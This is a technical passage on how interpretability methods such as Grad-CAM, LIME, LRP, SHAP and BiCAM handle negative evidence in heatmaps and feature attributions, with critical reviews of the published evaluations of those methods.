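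Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, found the same effect in VGG-16. For each photograph, they made one map for the highest-scoring class and one for the lowest-scoring class, then measured the correlation between the two. The average correlation was 0.03 for ordinary Grad-CAM and 0.69 when they took absolute values before adding the feature maps. In earlier layers, the correlation for the absolute version was 0.94 to 0.99. It was 0.37 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.48 for FullGrad, which adds up absolute values from every layer.

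Khakzar and colleagues also used photographs that contain several kinds of object. In the standard pointing game, a map passes if its brightest point lies on the object it is supposed to explain. Grad-CAM passed 74.1 per cent of the time. When they instead checked the map for the top class against every object in the photograph, Grad-CAM's accuracy fell to 48.9 per cent. This drop is expected, because a map for "cat" should not highlight the dog. The absolute version's accuracy fell only from 60.4 to 58.1 per cent, which suggests that its maps highlight the same object whatever the class.

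This seems to contradict Selvaraju and colleagues, who found that absolute gradients slightly reduced localisation error, from 59.65 to 58.19 per cent. But they warn that most ImageNet photographs contain just one class. If there is only one object to find, a map that highlights any conspicuous object will pass the localisation test.

Cai (2025), *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, also gives a theoretical reason to clip after the sum. Cai treats each grid position as a player in a cooperative game and approximates the score with a first-order expansion. The Shapley value of a position is then the sum, over all feature maps, of its gradient times its activation. Only the sign of this sum shows whether the position supports or opposes the prediction. Cai suggests that the map before the ReLU is the original explanation, since some of the regions the ReLU removes count against the prediction.

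The usual scores hardly penalise early clipping. Cai ran ResNet-50 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the average drop in confidence when the network was given only what the map highlighted. The drop was 13.84 per cent for Grad-CAM and 14.27 per cent for Grad-CAM++, against 67.35 per cent for random weights. However, the maps explained only the class the network predicted, so a map that highlights the same object for every class can still score well.

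The choice between logit and probability also affects what the ReLU removes. Cai proves that, before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map for a class's probability is a weighted sum of differences between that class's logit map and the logit maps of the other classes. Suppose an image is classified as a cat and dog is the only other likely class. A patch that raises the cat logit but raises the dog logit more will be bright in the cat logit map and missing from the cat probability map.

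Probability maps have the opposite problem when the network is almost certain. Cai shows a photograph of an axolotl that ResNet-18 classified with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The gradients of the probability were so small that the map failed to highlight the animal. To fix this, Cai explains the sum of the logit and the logarithm of the probability.

### Absolute gradients

Gradient saliency makes opposing pixels bright in the heatmap instead of discarding them. For example, a linear model might have four input pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and a black baseline. The last pixel affects the score through two routes inside the network, with slopes of +3 and −2.8.

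| Pixel | Gradient | Contribution | Value in the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, supports the class | +3 | +3 | 3 |
| White, opposes the class | −3 | −3 | 3 |
| Black | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| White, with two opposite routes | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.2 |

Three of the four pixels look equally important, although one supports the class, one opposes it and one contributes nothing relative to black. The map does correctly show that a small change to any of these three would move the score fifteen times as much as the same change to the fourth.

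The fourth pixel also shows a limit of taking absolute values, which people sometimes do to keep evidence from cancelling. Taking a gradient's magnitude prevents cancellation between pixels, or between noisy copies of an image, but it can't undo cancellation between routes inside the network, because the gradient is already the net effect of those routes.

For a colour image, the software must also combine each pixel's red, green and blue gradients into one value. A pixel whose gradients are +0.5 for red, −0.9 for green and 0 for blue gets 0.9 if the software takes the largest magnitude, as Simonyan and colleagues do. It gets 1.4 if the software adds the magnitudes and −0.4 if it adds the signed values, so two programs can draw different maps from the same gradients.

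### LIME's image display

LIME calculates signed weights for the patches of a photograph, so the negative values are usually lost when the explanation is displayed. According to *What does LIME really see in images?*, users generally highlight the patches with the largest positive coefficients, usually five. The LIME repository, however, also includes a picture that shows evidence both for and against "cat".

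The default depends on the package. In the R version of LIME, show_negative defaults to FALSE, so areas that contradict the prediction stay hidden unless the user asks for them (R Documentation, *Display image explanations as superpixel areas*). DIANNA, a Python package that includes LIME, sets positive_only to False by default and can also return the weights.

Suppose LIME gives the cat's ears a weight of +0.30, its whiskers +0.12, the dog's muzzle −0.25 and the wall +0.01. By default, the R package hides negative weights and any weight smaller than 0.02 in absolute value, so it marks the ears and whiskers but leaves both the muzzle and the wall unmarked. Setting show_negative to TRUE makes the muzzle appear. A display of the five largest positive weights has a different flaw, because it would highlight the wall along with the ears even though the wall's weight is close to zero.

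The strength and choice of colour need checking too. VisuaLIME's developers, who wrote an alternative implementation, found that the original program bases a patch's opacity on the brightest colour channel in that part of the photograph, not on the patch's weight. A strongly coloured patch may therefore have a small weight. The R package outlines supporting areas in blue and contradicting ones in red, but the Python package's text explanations use blue for negative words and orange for positive ones. Someone who switches between them could easily read an explanation backwards.

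### Removing negative values inside the network

Positive-only propagation discards negative values at every layer from the output back to the image, which is much more damaging than clipping them from a finished map.

Guided backpropagation passes a gradient back through a neuron only if the neuron is active and the gradient is positive. LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 instead divides each neuron's score among the inputs that pushed it up:

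share of input i = max(wᵢhᵢ, 0) / Σₖ max(wₖhₖ, 0)

Here hᵢ is the activity of input i and wᵢ is its weight. In the loan neuron for applicant B, income contributes 1.9, tenure 1.2 and debt −2.6, for an output of 0.5. The rule gives income a score of 0.31, tenure 0.19 and debt 0. These scores add up to 0.5, so they would pass a completeness check even though they leave out debt, the largest contribution in magnitude.

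Removing negative values at each layer can also remove supporting evidence. Suppose an active neuron lowers the score for "zebra", and a striped pattern suppresses that neuron. Both connections are negative, so the stripes raise the zebra score, as the ordinary gradient shows. Guided backpropagation stops at the negative gradient, and LRP gives the neuron no score to pass on, so both methods assign the stripes zero.

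*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) shows that the problem is worse in a deep network. The LRP rule amounts to multiplying the scores by one matrix per layer, and none of these matrices contains a negative number. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, whose columns all point in the same direction. The heatmap therefore shows nearly the same pattern whatever scores enter at the output, apart from a constant factor that rescaling removes.

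This can happen quickly. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each passes 60 per cent of its score to the neuron directly below it and 40 per cent to the other neuron in that lower layer.

| Layers passed | Scores when explaining "cat" | Scores when explaining "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

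After three layers, the explanations are almost indistinguishable. If one of the two 40 per cent connections were negative, the cat and dog scores would stay at right angles through any number of layers.

The researchers tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and a small six-layer network on CIFAR-10, using 200 images. They fed in random scores at the output and measured how similar the results became as they propagated back through the network. For all but two of the propagation methods, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. For positive-only LRP, the median was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. The researchers also used LRP to explain "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same photograph in VGG-16, and the two maps looked the same.

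Sixt and colleagues' explanation also accounts for an exception, DeepLIFT, whose maps continued to depend on the class. DeepLIFT carries positive and negative scores through the network and lets a negative weight turn one into the other. When they removed this exchange and kept everything else, DeepLIFT's maps converged too. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between methods because only one thing changed.

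Keeping some negative scores does not always help. LRP with α = 2 and β = 1, the most common setting that includes them, still converged. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less in VGG-16, but the maps were noisy.

Methods that report separate positive and negative totals may also be affected, though Sixt and colleagues do not discuss this. The difference between the totals may still depend on the class, as it does in DeepLIFT. But the size of each total is still computed with matrices that have no negative numbers, so each total on its own could look much the same for every class. When CAFE's totals are displayed as separate heatmaps, comparing each heatmap across at least two classes would help check for this.

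Khakzar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by switching off the positive filter. They again measured the correlation between maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes in VGG-16.

| Method | Positive values only | Positive and negative values |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation (plain gradients without the filter) | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| RectGrad, which keeps only the largest gradients | 0.99 | 0.72 |
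| LRP | 0.99 | 0.59 |

The filter makes the maps less sensitive to the class, but removing it doesn't make them reliable. Khakzar and colleagues note that the unfiltered maps still looked alike for many photographs, and a correlation of 0.44 doesn't show that the differences are in the right places.

Several groups had already noticed the problem and proposed fixes, which Sixt and colleagues consider inadequate. One fix uses signed scores for the last few layers and LRP-αβ for the rest. In VGG-16, choosing a different class then changed the brightness of broad areas but not the details within them. Another subtracts a map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class. When the two maps are nearly identical, the difference is small, but rescaling can make it look convincing. A third, contrastive excitation backpropagation, changes only the final layer and would fail again in a network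 with more fully connected layers.

Sixt and colleagues also explain why people could use these maps for years without noticing the flaw. There is no correct heatmap to compare with, so people can easily blame the network for a strange one, and the standard image collections mostly show one object per picture. In some applications, the flaw may not matter much. Maps of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans can still be useful, because local features are enough to predict the disease and the scans contain little conflicting evidence.

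### The case for using magnitudes

Huang and Liu (2024), in *Guided AbsoluteGrad*, argue that negative gradients mark important pixels and that a heatmap should include them. They describe three ways in which researchers have interpreted negative gradients:

- **Evidence unrelated to the class or against it.** Guided backpropagation attributes negative gradients to neurons that are inactive for the class, and Grad-CAM attributes them to other objects.
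- **It depends on the data.** SmoothGrad's developers leave the choice to the user, and DeepLIFT keeps the two signs apart.
- **Evidence about the class.** Some researchers suggest that negative gradients form around important features and complete the picture, or that the size of a gradient is more informative than its direction.

Much of this disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. The final-layer activations that Grad-CAM uses are normally zero or above, so a negative product of weight and activation means the region lowered the score relative to no activation. The sign of a pixel's gradient doesn't show whether the pixel raised or lowered the score, as the dark and white balls in the SmoothGrad paper illustrate. So someone can accept Grad-CAM's reason for clipping and still object to deleting negative pixel gradients.

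Huang and Liu's method makes several noisy copies of an image, computes the gradients for each and averages their magnitudes. It then reduces the values of pixels whose gradients vary little between copies, on the theory that important pixels react strongly to noise. In the main experiments, the 15 per cent of pixels with the most variation kept their full value.

The researchers tested Guided AbsoluteGrad on everyday photographs from ImageNet-S, skin images from ISIC and scenes from Places365. Their own measure, RCAP, gives a map a higher score when its brightness is concentrated in a small area and when that area lets the network recognise the class. Guided AbsoluteGrad scored 0.44, 0.57 and 0.16 on the three collections, ahead of the seven other gradient methods each time. Grad-CAM scored 0.41, 0.64 and 0.27, beating Guided AbsoluteGrad on the last two.

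The variance filter seems to help mostly by reducing visual noise. On ImageNet-S, it raised RCAP from 0.31 to 0.44. But the insertion score, which measures the network's confidence as pixels are added in order of importance, was 0.68 with or without the filter.

In a separate experiment, Huang and Liu isolated the effect of the sign by modifying five existing methods to keep only positive gradients, only negative gradients, or the magnitudes of all gradients. The table shows the average result relative to the unmodified methods, where 1 means no change, for ImageNet-S, ISIC and Places365 in that order. In the deletion test, which removes the most important pixels first, lower is better.

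| Gradients used | RCAP | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 1.71, 1.00, 2.26 | 1.05, 1.00, 1.10 | 0.94, 0.96, 0.89 |
| Negative only | 1.34, 0.98, 1.73 | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 1.08, 1.02, 1.11 |
| Magnitudes | 2.00, 0.98, 1.64 | 1.11, 1.01, 1.12 | 1.05, 0.98, 1.03 |

Negative gradients alone scored only 2 per cent worse than the unmodified methods on the insertion test, so they can't be just noise. Whether magnitudes are better than positive gradients depends on the test. Magnitudes scored better on insertion in all three collections, positive gradients scored better on deletion in all three, and the RCAP results were mixed.

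The experiments used only images that the network classified correctly with more than 90 per cent confidence. Strong evidence for another class is probably rare in such images. The tests therefore show that magnitudes help to locate what the network recognised, but not what happens in a photograph with a cat and a dog, where Khakzar and colleagues found that taking absolute values did the most harm.

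### Which question each treatment suits

| Question | Suitable treatment | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the object of this class? | Grad-CAM with the ReLU after the sum | Regions that lowered the score, and regions where evidence cancelled |
| Which pixels would change the score most if someone altered them slightly? | Absolute gradients | Whether the present pixel value helps or hurts |
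| Which patches support this class? | LIME with positive weights only | Patches that count against the class |
| What patterns in the picture do the network's layers respond to, whatever the class? | Positive-only propagation | Nearly everything specific to the class |

None of these treatments suits the question "Why did the network choose cat over dog?" when the image contains evidence for both. A signed contrast between the two classes can address it, and methods such as BiCAM keep the opposing regions visible in their heatmaps. If only a clipped Grad-CAM map for "cat" is available, comparing it with the one for "dog" helps, provided both show their original values. If each map is scaled separately, weak evidence for dog can look as strong as the evidence for cat.

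## Making heatmaps that show evidence for and against a class

A signed heatmap uses one colour for regions that raise a class's score and another for regions that lower it. Grad-CAM and gradient saliency need only small changes to produce one for a convolutional network. Vision transformers, a newer kind of image model, need a different calculation, which BiCAM provides.

### Running Grad-CAM on negated gradients

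To recover the regions that Grad-CAM's ReLU removes, Selvaraju and colleagues run the method again with a minus sign in front of each gradient:

αₖ = average over all positions of ( −∂y / ∂Aᵏ )

Here y is the class score and Aᵏ is the k-th feature map. In the earlier example of a photograph with a cat and a dog, the weights for "cat" change from +1 and −1 to −1 and +1. The sums become −3 for the cat's ears, −0.2 for the overlapping fur, +2 for the dog's muzzle and 0 for the wall, so only the muzzle remains after the ReLU. Drawing the original map in red and the new one in blue, on the same scale, gives a signed heatmap with the ears in red at 3 and the muzzle in blue at 2. Deleting the ReLU from the code produces the same heatmap in one run. Neither method shows that the overlapping fur contains evidence both for and against "cat".

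*Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes this map from Contrast-CAM, an extension of Grad-CAM for questions such as "Why cat rather than dog?" The negated map shows what lowers the cat score, regardless of how it affects other classes. A region that lowers the cat and dog scores equally would be blue in the map for "cat" but shouldn't appear in a contrast between the two.

### Keeping the signs of pixel gradients

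*A matter of attitude* (2023) replaces the usual map of absolute gradients with two maps. The positive map shows pixels that would raise the predicted class's score if they were brighter, and the negative map shows pixels that would raise it if they were darker. Rescaling a single signed map gives pixels with zero gradient a medium brightness, which makes them look important. Drawing the positive and negative maps separately avoids this problem.

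The paper also compares classes, calling a pixel active if the predicted class has the highest gradient there and inactive if it has the lowest. Suppose the predicted class is "cat", and brightening a pixel raises the cat score at a rate of 2 and the dog score at a rate of 3. The pixel is positive for "cat" but not active, because the dog score rises faster. This comparison partly deals with features that raise a class's logit but lower its probability. However, it doesn't account for how likely the other classes are, so a pixel can be left out of the active map because of a class with almost no chance of winning.

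To test the maps, the researchers painted pixels black or white in order of importance and recorded how often the network kept its original prediction. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, and a lower number means predictions changed sooner. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Network and images | Black: absolute, positive, active | White: absolute, negative, inactive |
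|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 0.23, 0.14, 0.15 | 0.21, 0.14, 0.15 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.23, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.22, 0.12, 0.12 |
| Small network, Imagenette | 0.24, 0.12, 0.16 | 0.21, 0.11, 0.14 |
| ResNet-18, Imagenette | 0.26, 0.14, 0.14 | 0.23, 0.18, 0.16 |
| Pretrained ResNet-18, Imagenette | 0.28, 0.21, 0.24 | 0.26, 0.20, 0.23 |
| Pretrained ConvNeXt, Imagenette | 0.49, 0.37, 0.39 | 0.46, 0.37, 0.42 |

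The signed maps beat the absolute map every time, but the test favours them. Blackening a pixel with a positive gradient should lower the score, while the absolute map also includes pixels that would raise the score if blackened. The results show that the sign of a gradient, which describes the effect of a tiny change, often predicts the effect of a large one too, but not that signed maps find more important pixels.

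Comparing classes brought little benefit. The active map never beat the positive one, and the inactive map beat the negative one in only one of the six cases. *A matter of attitude* suggests that pure black and white may be too extreme as replacement pixel values. The active and inactive maps also run out of non-zero pixels after about half the image, while the simpler maps run out after about 80 per cent, and this difference could affect the comparison.

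Like other maps of raw gradients, these show whether to brighten or darken a pixel, not whether the present pixel supports the class.

### Why transformers need their own method

A vision transformer cuts a photograph into patches, typically in a 14 by 14 grid, and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, an operation called attention lets the tokens exchange information. Many of these models also have a class token, which collects information for the final classification and doesn't represent any particular patch.

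A transformer has no direct equivalent of a convolutional feature map, so anyone who applies Grad-CAM to one has to choose a substitute. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, count well over 100 plausible maps for one standard model, ViT-B/16, depending on the choice of layer, representation and gradients. When they used different variants to explain the same correct prediction for a photograph of a terrier, some maps highlighted the dog and others looked almost inverted. Of the 175 papers they audited, 101 cited only the original Grad-CAM or related methods for convolutional networks, and only 26 justified their adaptation or cited earlier work that applied Grad-CAM to transformers.

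"Grad-CAM without the ReLU" is not a sufficient description of a signed heatmap for a transformer, because the same region could be red in one version and blue in another.

*Attention Guided CAM* (Leem and Seo, 2024) introduces AGCAM, which multiplies attention by gradients but sets negative gradients to zero before adding up the layers. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (Brocki, Binda and Chung, 2023) introduces CDAM, which keeps the signs. CDAM multiplies the tokens that enter the last attention layer by the gradients of the class score, then colours positive results orange and negative ones blue.

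### How BiCAM works

BiCAM, short for bidirectional class activation mapping, also keeps the signs but draws on more layers. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, use the last two thirds of the layers, which means the last eight of twelve in ViT-B/16. They cite earlier research that found the most class-specific information in the later layers. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model and record how much attention the class token pays to each patch. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and BiCAM records them separately. It also divides the raw attention scores by 2 before applying softmax, which spreads the attention more evenly.
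2. Record each patch's value vector, the information that the patch offers to the class token.
3. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to what the class token receives in each layer.
4. Multiply these quantities and add the results over all heads and selected layers, without a ReLU or any other clipping.

For patch i, the result is

Mᵢ = Σ over layers and heads of αᵢ × (vᵢ · w)

where αᵢ is the attention to the patch, vᵢ is its value vector and w is the gradient. The dot product vᵢ · w estimates whether the patch's information raises or lowers the class score. Attention is never negative, so the sign of each term comes entirely from the dot product. BiCAM then arranges the patch scores in a grid and enlarges it to the size of the photograph.

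In an ordinary attention head, the class token receives the attention-weighted sum of all the value vectors. Multiplying this sum by the gradient gives a first-order estimate of its contribution to the class score, and BiCAM's formula divides that estimate among the patches. But softening the attention changes the estimate, and adding eight layers together can count the same information more than once, so the values in a BiCAM map do not add up to the logit.

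Su and Luo demonstrate the method on a photograph of an elephant and a zebra. The heatmap for "tusker" shows the elephant in red and the zebra in blue, and the colours swap in the heatmap for "zebra". The table uses invented numbers to show how this could happen in one attention head, and omits the step of softening the attention.

| Patch | Attention | Dot product for "tusker" | Score for "tusker" | Dot product for "zebra" | Score for "zebra" |
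|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 0.5 | +2 | +1.0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Zebra | 0.4 | −1.5 | −0.6 | +2 | +0.8 |
| Grass | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a clipped map for "tusker", the zebra and the grass would both score zero. Softening the attention as BiCAM does changes the elephant's score to +0.85 and the zebra's to −0.57, which keeps the signs the same but slightly shifts the balance between positive and negative evidence.

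BiCAM adds scores across heads and layers, so positive and negative evidence can still cancel. If a patch scores +0.6 in one head and −0.6 in another, the two scores sum to zero, and the patch looks the same as one that scored zero in both.

The evidence doesn't always follow the outlines of objects. Brocki and colleagues used a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, and measured its similarity to 30 other pictures of zebras. CDAM marked part of the elephant's trunk as zebra-like, probably because its wrinkles resemble stripes. When they compared the photograph with pictures of African elephants instead, parts of the trunk counted against the match. This is useful to know about the model, but a test that requires the whole elephant to be red would count it as an error.

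### Localisation and the 0.5 threshold

To test how well the maps locate objects, Su and Luo rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1. They marked everything above 0.5 as the object and compared this area with human annotations. Precision is the share of the marked area that lies on the object, and recall is the share of the object that the marked area covers. Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap between the marked area and the object, divided by the total area they cover together.

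They scored a single signed map on ImageNet. Photographs in VOC 2012 and COCO often contain several kinds of object, so on those datasets they compared the positive values with the target object and the negative values with the other objects.

| Images and method | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AGCAM | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet, BiCAM | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| VOC, AGCAM | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
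| VOC, BiCAM positive | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| VOC, BiCAM negative | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| COCO, AGCAM | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| COCO, BiCAM positive | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| COCO, BiCAM negative | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

BiCAM has the highest IoU on all three collections, by about 0.01 to 0.02. On ImageNet, however, it covers nearly the whole object but also marks a lot of background. It correctly classifies 63 per cent of pixels as object or background, compared with 73 per cent for AGCAM.

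Su and Luo attribute the low precision to the signed values, which they say broaden coverage. The threshold is probably a large part of the reason. They took the thresholding procedure from Leem and Seo, whose maps have no negative values. In a signed map, the position of zero after rescaling depends on the most negative value in that photograph's map.

| Lowest and highest values | Zero after rescaling | Original value at the 0.5 threshold |
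|---|---|---|
| 0 and +3 | 0 | +1.5 |
| −2 and +3 | 0.4 | +0.5 |
| −3 and +3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −5 and +3 | 0.625 | −1 |

In the last row, the procedure marks neutral background as part of the object, along with regions that count mildly against the class. One strongly opposing patch is enough to cause this, even if the other patches stay the same. The loss of precision disappeared on VOC and COCO, where the positive values had their own map. That fits this explanation, though the photographs also differed.

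Fixed thresholds cause problems even for unsigned maps. In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) found that the best threshold depends heavily on the data and the network. When they gave each method its best threshold and the same amount of annotated data for tuning, five newer methods showed no major improvement over class activation mapping, the predecessor of Grad-CAM. Where object masks are available, they recommend a score that combines precision and recall over all thresholds.

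Dividing a signed map by its largest absolute value would also help, because this keeps zero at zero. So would scoring its positive and negative values separately.

The negative maps' scores are harder to judge. On VOC, their IoU is higher than those of two older methods, Attention Rollout (0.07) and an LRP-based method (0.17), but on COCO it is slightly lower than both. Su and Luo conclude that the negative maps capture competing objects rather than random noise, and suggest that models learn stronger representations of target objects than of anything else. Comparing the negative maps with random ones would have tested the first claim more directly.

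The older methods also had an easier task, because Su and Luo scored them on the target object. Another object in the photograph does not necessarily count against the class. A car mirror, for example, may support "car", and a correct negative map would then leave it out and score lower.

### Removing patches

Su and Luo also blacked out the 196 patches one at a time, once from the highest score to the lowest and once in the reverse order. If the map is good, the model should fail quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. Their faithfulness score is the difference between the areas under the two curves.

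| Images | AGCAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.369 | 0.382 |
| VOC, two classes | 0.427 | 0.463 |
| COCO, two classes | 0.414 | 0.441 |

The ImageNet comparison is the least convincing. The figures for AGCAM and the two older methods match to four decimal places those that Leem and Seo published in 2024, but Leem and Seo removed pixels rather than whole patches. If Su and Luo reused these figures, the 0.013 difference could come from the different removal procedures. Su and Luo report that BiCAM's advantage is statistically significant on all three collections, which would normally require rerunning the other methods. But it would be surprising if new runs matched the published figures exactly.

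The VOC and COCO results provide better evidence for BiCAM, though not necessarily for its negative values. Brocki and colleagues point out that masking regions with correct negative scores may raise the logit, so a signed map should have an advantage when the lowest-scoring patches are removed first. On VOC, the result for this order improved only from 0.928 to 0.931. Most of BiCAM's gain came from removing the highest-scoring patches first. However, 0.928 left little room for improvement, so the small gain doesn't show that the negative values are wrong.

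The results also depend on settings that Su and Luo chose using VOC, one of the collections on which they report BiCAM's performance.

| Setting on VOC | IoU | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Last eight layers, attention scores divided by 2 | 0.370 | 0.463 |
| All twelve layers | 0.284 | 0.475 |
| Attention scores not divided | 0.105 | 0.447 |
| Attention scores divided by 3 | 0.206 | 0.490 |

The chosen settings give the best localisation, but using all the layers or dividing by 3 gives higher faithfulness. Either change would lower BiCAM's IoU well below AGCAM's 0.356. The settings with higher faithfulness seem more suitable for someone who wants to explain a decision rather than outline an object.

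BiCAM takes little compute because it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model. Su and Luo report that it is 8.4 times as fast as the LRP-based method. They also show example maps for two other transformers, DeiT and Swin. In their conference slides, they describe the DeiT results as similar and the Swin results as dissimilar.

### What a blue region means

Su and Luo use the local gradient to define the negative values in a BiCAM map, which appear in blue. These values therefore measure how the class score would change if the model's internal signals changed very slightly, and removing a blue region would not necessarily raise the score.

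As in the earlier dose example, the gradient can be negative even though the signal as a whole raised the class score. Weakening the signal slightly would then raise the score, while removing it entirely would lower it.

The negated Grad-CAM map has the same limitation. Selvaraju and colleagues write that removing the concepts in its highlighted regions would make the model more confident in the class, but the gradient alone can't guarantee this. When they compared ordinary Grad-CAM maps with the effects of masking patches in 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation was a weak 0.254, though higher than for three existing methods.

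It can help to average the gradient between an empty token and the actual one, as integrated gradients does with inputs. Brocki and colleagues do this in Integrated CDAM, a version of CDAM, but it covers only the last transformer block.

They also tested whether signed values predict the effect of removal. They blurred random squares in 1,000 photographs that contained several objects, and correlated the sum of the map's values in each square with the change in the logit. The correlations, added up across square sizes, were 13.0 for Integrated CDAM, 12.2 for ordinary CDAM and 8.6 for Grad-CAM, where higher is better. When they used the CDAM map for a different object in the same photograph, the correlation became negative, as it should if evidence for one object counts against the other.

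This is encouraging for signed maps in general, but Su and Luo left CDAM out of their comparison and didn't run this test on BiCAM. Masking a blue region and running the model again is a good way to check that the region counted against a class before saying so.

### The positive-to-negative ratio

Su and Luo also reduce each map to one number, the positive-to-negative ratio:

PNR = Σ max(Mᵢ, 0) / ( Σ max(−Mᵢ, 0) + ε )

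The ratio's numerator is the positive total, and its denominator is the negative total plus a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero. The ratio works for any signed attributions. The two loan applicants have the same net score of +0.5, but A's ratio is 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 and B's is 3.1 / 2.6 ≈ 1.19, which shows that B's case is much more contested.

The ratio of positive to negative evidence doesn't show how much evidence there is, since 0.07 against 0.02 also gives 3.5. It also becomes unstable when the negative total is small. If A's debt were only 200 dollars above average instead of 2,000, the ratio would jump from 3.5 to 35, while the probability of approval would rise only from 0.62 to 0.66.

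Averaging the ratios can also mislead. Ratios of 4 and ¼ describe cases that are equally lopsided in opposite directions, but their average is about 2.1, which suggests that support dominates. Averaging their logarithms gives zero, which correctly shows that the two cases balance.

Su and Luo use the ratio to look for adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the model give a wrong answer. They expected these alterations to disturb the balance of evidence, and tested three standard attacks on VOC photographs containing at least two kinds of object.

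| Attack | Average change in the ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | +0.57 | 0.781 |
| C&W | +0.79 | 0.842 |
| MI-FGSM | +0.46 | 0.764 |
| Average | +0.61 | 0.796 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An average of 0.796 means the ratio helps somewhat to distinguish attacked images from clean ones, but a detector with this AUROC would make many mistakes.

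A bigger problem is that the detection score is the altered image's ratio minus the clean original's ratio. Someone who has the original can compare the two images directly and doesn't need a detector. Without the original, a user would have to judge the ratio alone, and that ratio may vary more between ordinary photographs than it changes under an attack. It is also unclear which clean scores went into the AUROC, because a clean image's ratio minus itself is always zero.

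Su and Luo acknowledge that they did not compare the ratio with dedicated detectors or test it against adaptive attackers. An adaptive attacker knows about the check and could look for a change that fools the model while keeping the ratio normal.

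## Summarising and presenting evidence on both sides

Even if a method keeps the signs, software usually condenses the scores before anyone reads them, by averaging them over many cases, listing only the largest or turning them into colours. Each of these steps can hide the evidence on one side.

### Averaging over many cases

Suppose a lender wants to know which features matter at one of its branches. The table gives made-up SHAP values for four applicants there, in logits for approval, with the average applicant across all branches as the baseline. The positive mean is the average after setting negative values to zero. The negative mean is the average after setting positive values to zero, with the minus sign dropped.

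| Feature | SHAP values | Mean absolute value | Signed mean | Positive mean | Negative mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | +1.5, −1.5, +1.3, −1.3 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Missed payments | +0.2, +0.2, +0.2, −3.0 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Income | +0.9, +0.7, +0.8, +0.8 | 0.8 | +0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Tenure | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Debt ranks first by mean absolute value, which measures how far a feature moves the score on average, in either direction. The usual "feature importance" bar chart plots this value, so it doesn't show that debt helped two applicants and hurt the other two.

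Debt ranks last by the size of its signed mean because its four values cancel. The signed mean measures how much a feature raised or lowered the group's average score relative to the baseline. It helps answer questions such as "Why does this branch approve fewer people than the others?", but a feature with a signed mean of zero can still matter to individual applicants.

The positive and negative means show how much each feature helped and how much it hurt. Income has the largest positive mean, and missed payments have the largest negative mean. Adding a feature's two means gives its mean absolute value, and subtracting the negative mean from the positive gives its signed mean, so anyone who has both of these usual summaries can work out the positive and negative means.

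A signed mean over a whole dataset gives very little information if the baseline comes from the same data. The average prediction then equals the baseline output so, by completeness, the signed means of all features must add up to zero. In a linear model like the lender's, each signed mean is zero.

Averages also hide how common an effect is. The negative mean of 0.75 for missed payments comes from a single applicant, while tenure lowered everyone's score a little. Reporting the share of applicants with a negative value, or plotting one dot per applicant, would show this difference. Neither can show positive and negative effects that cancelled out within a single applicant's SHAP value.

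### Short lists, rescaling and colours

Explanations of single decisions often list only the features with the largest attributions by magnitude. Suppose an applicant's three largest attributions are +1.2, +1.0 and +0.9, and seven other features have −0.4 each. A list of the top three shows 3.1 of positive evidence and no negative evidence, although the seven omitted features add up to −2.8 and the net score is only +0.3.

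A bar for "all other features" would help here by showing −2.8, but it would show zero if those features contributed +2 and −2. It is safer to list the largest supporting and opposing features separately, with a remainder for each side.

Rescaling each case by its largest value hides how strong the evidence is. Suppose one applicant has +0.3 logits of support and −0.2 of opposition, and another has +3.0 and −2.0. Both charts then show bars of 1 and −0.67. But removing the opposition would raise the first applicant's probability of approval from 0.52 to 0.57, and the second's from 0.73 to 0.95. Drawing both charts on the same logit scale keeps this difference visible.

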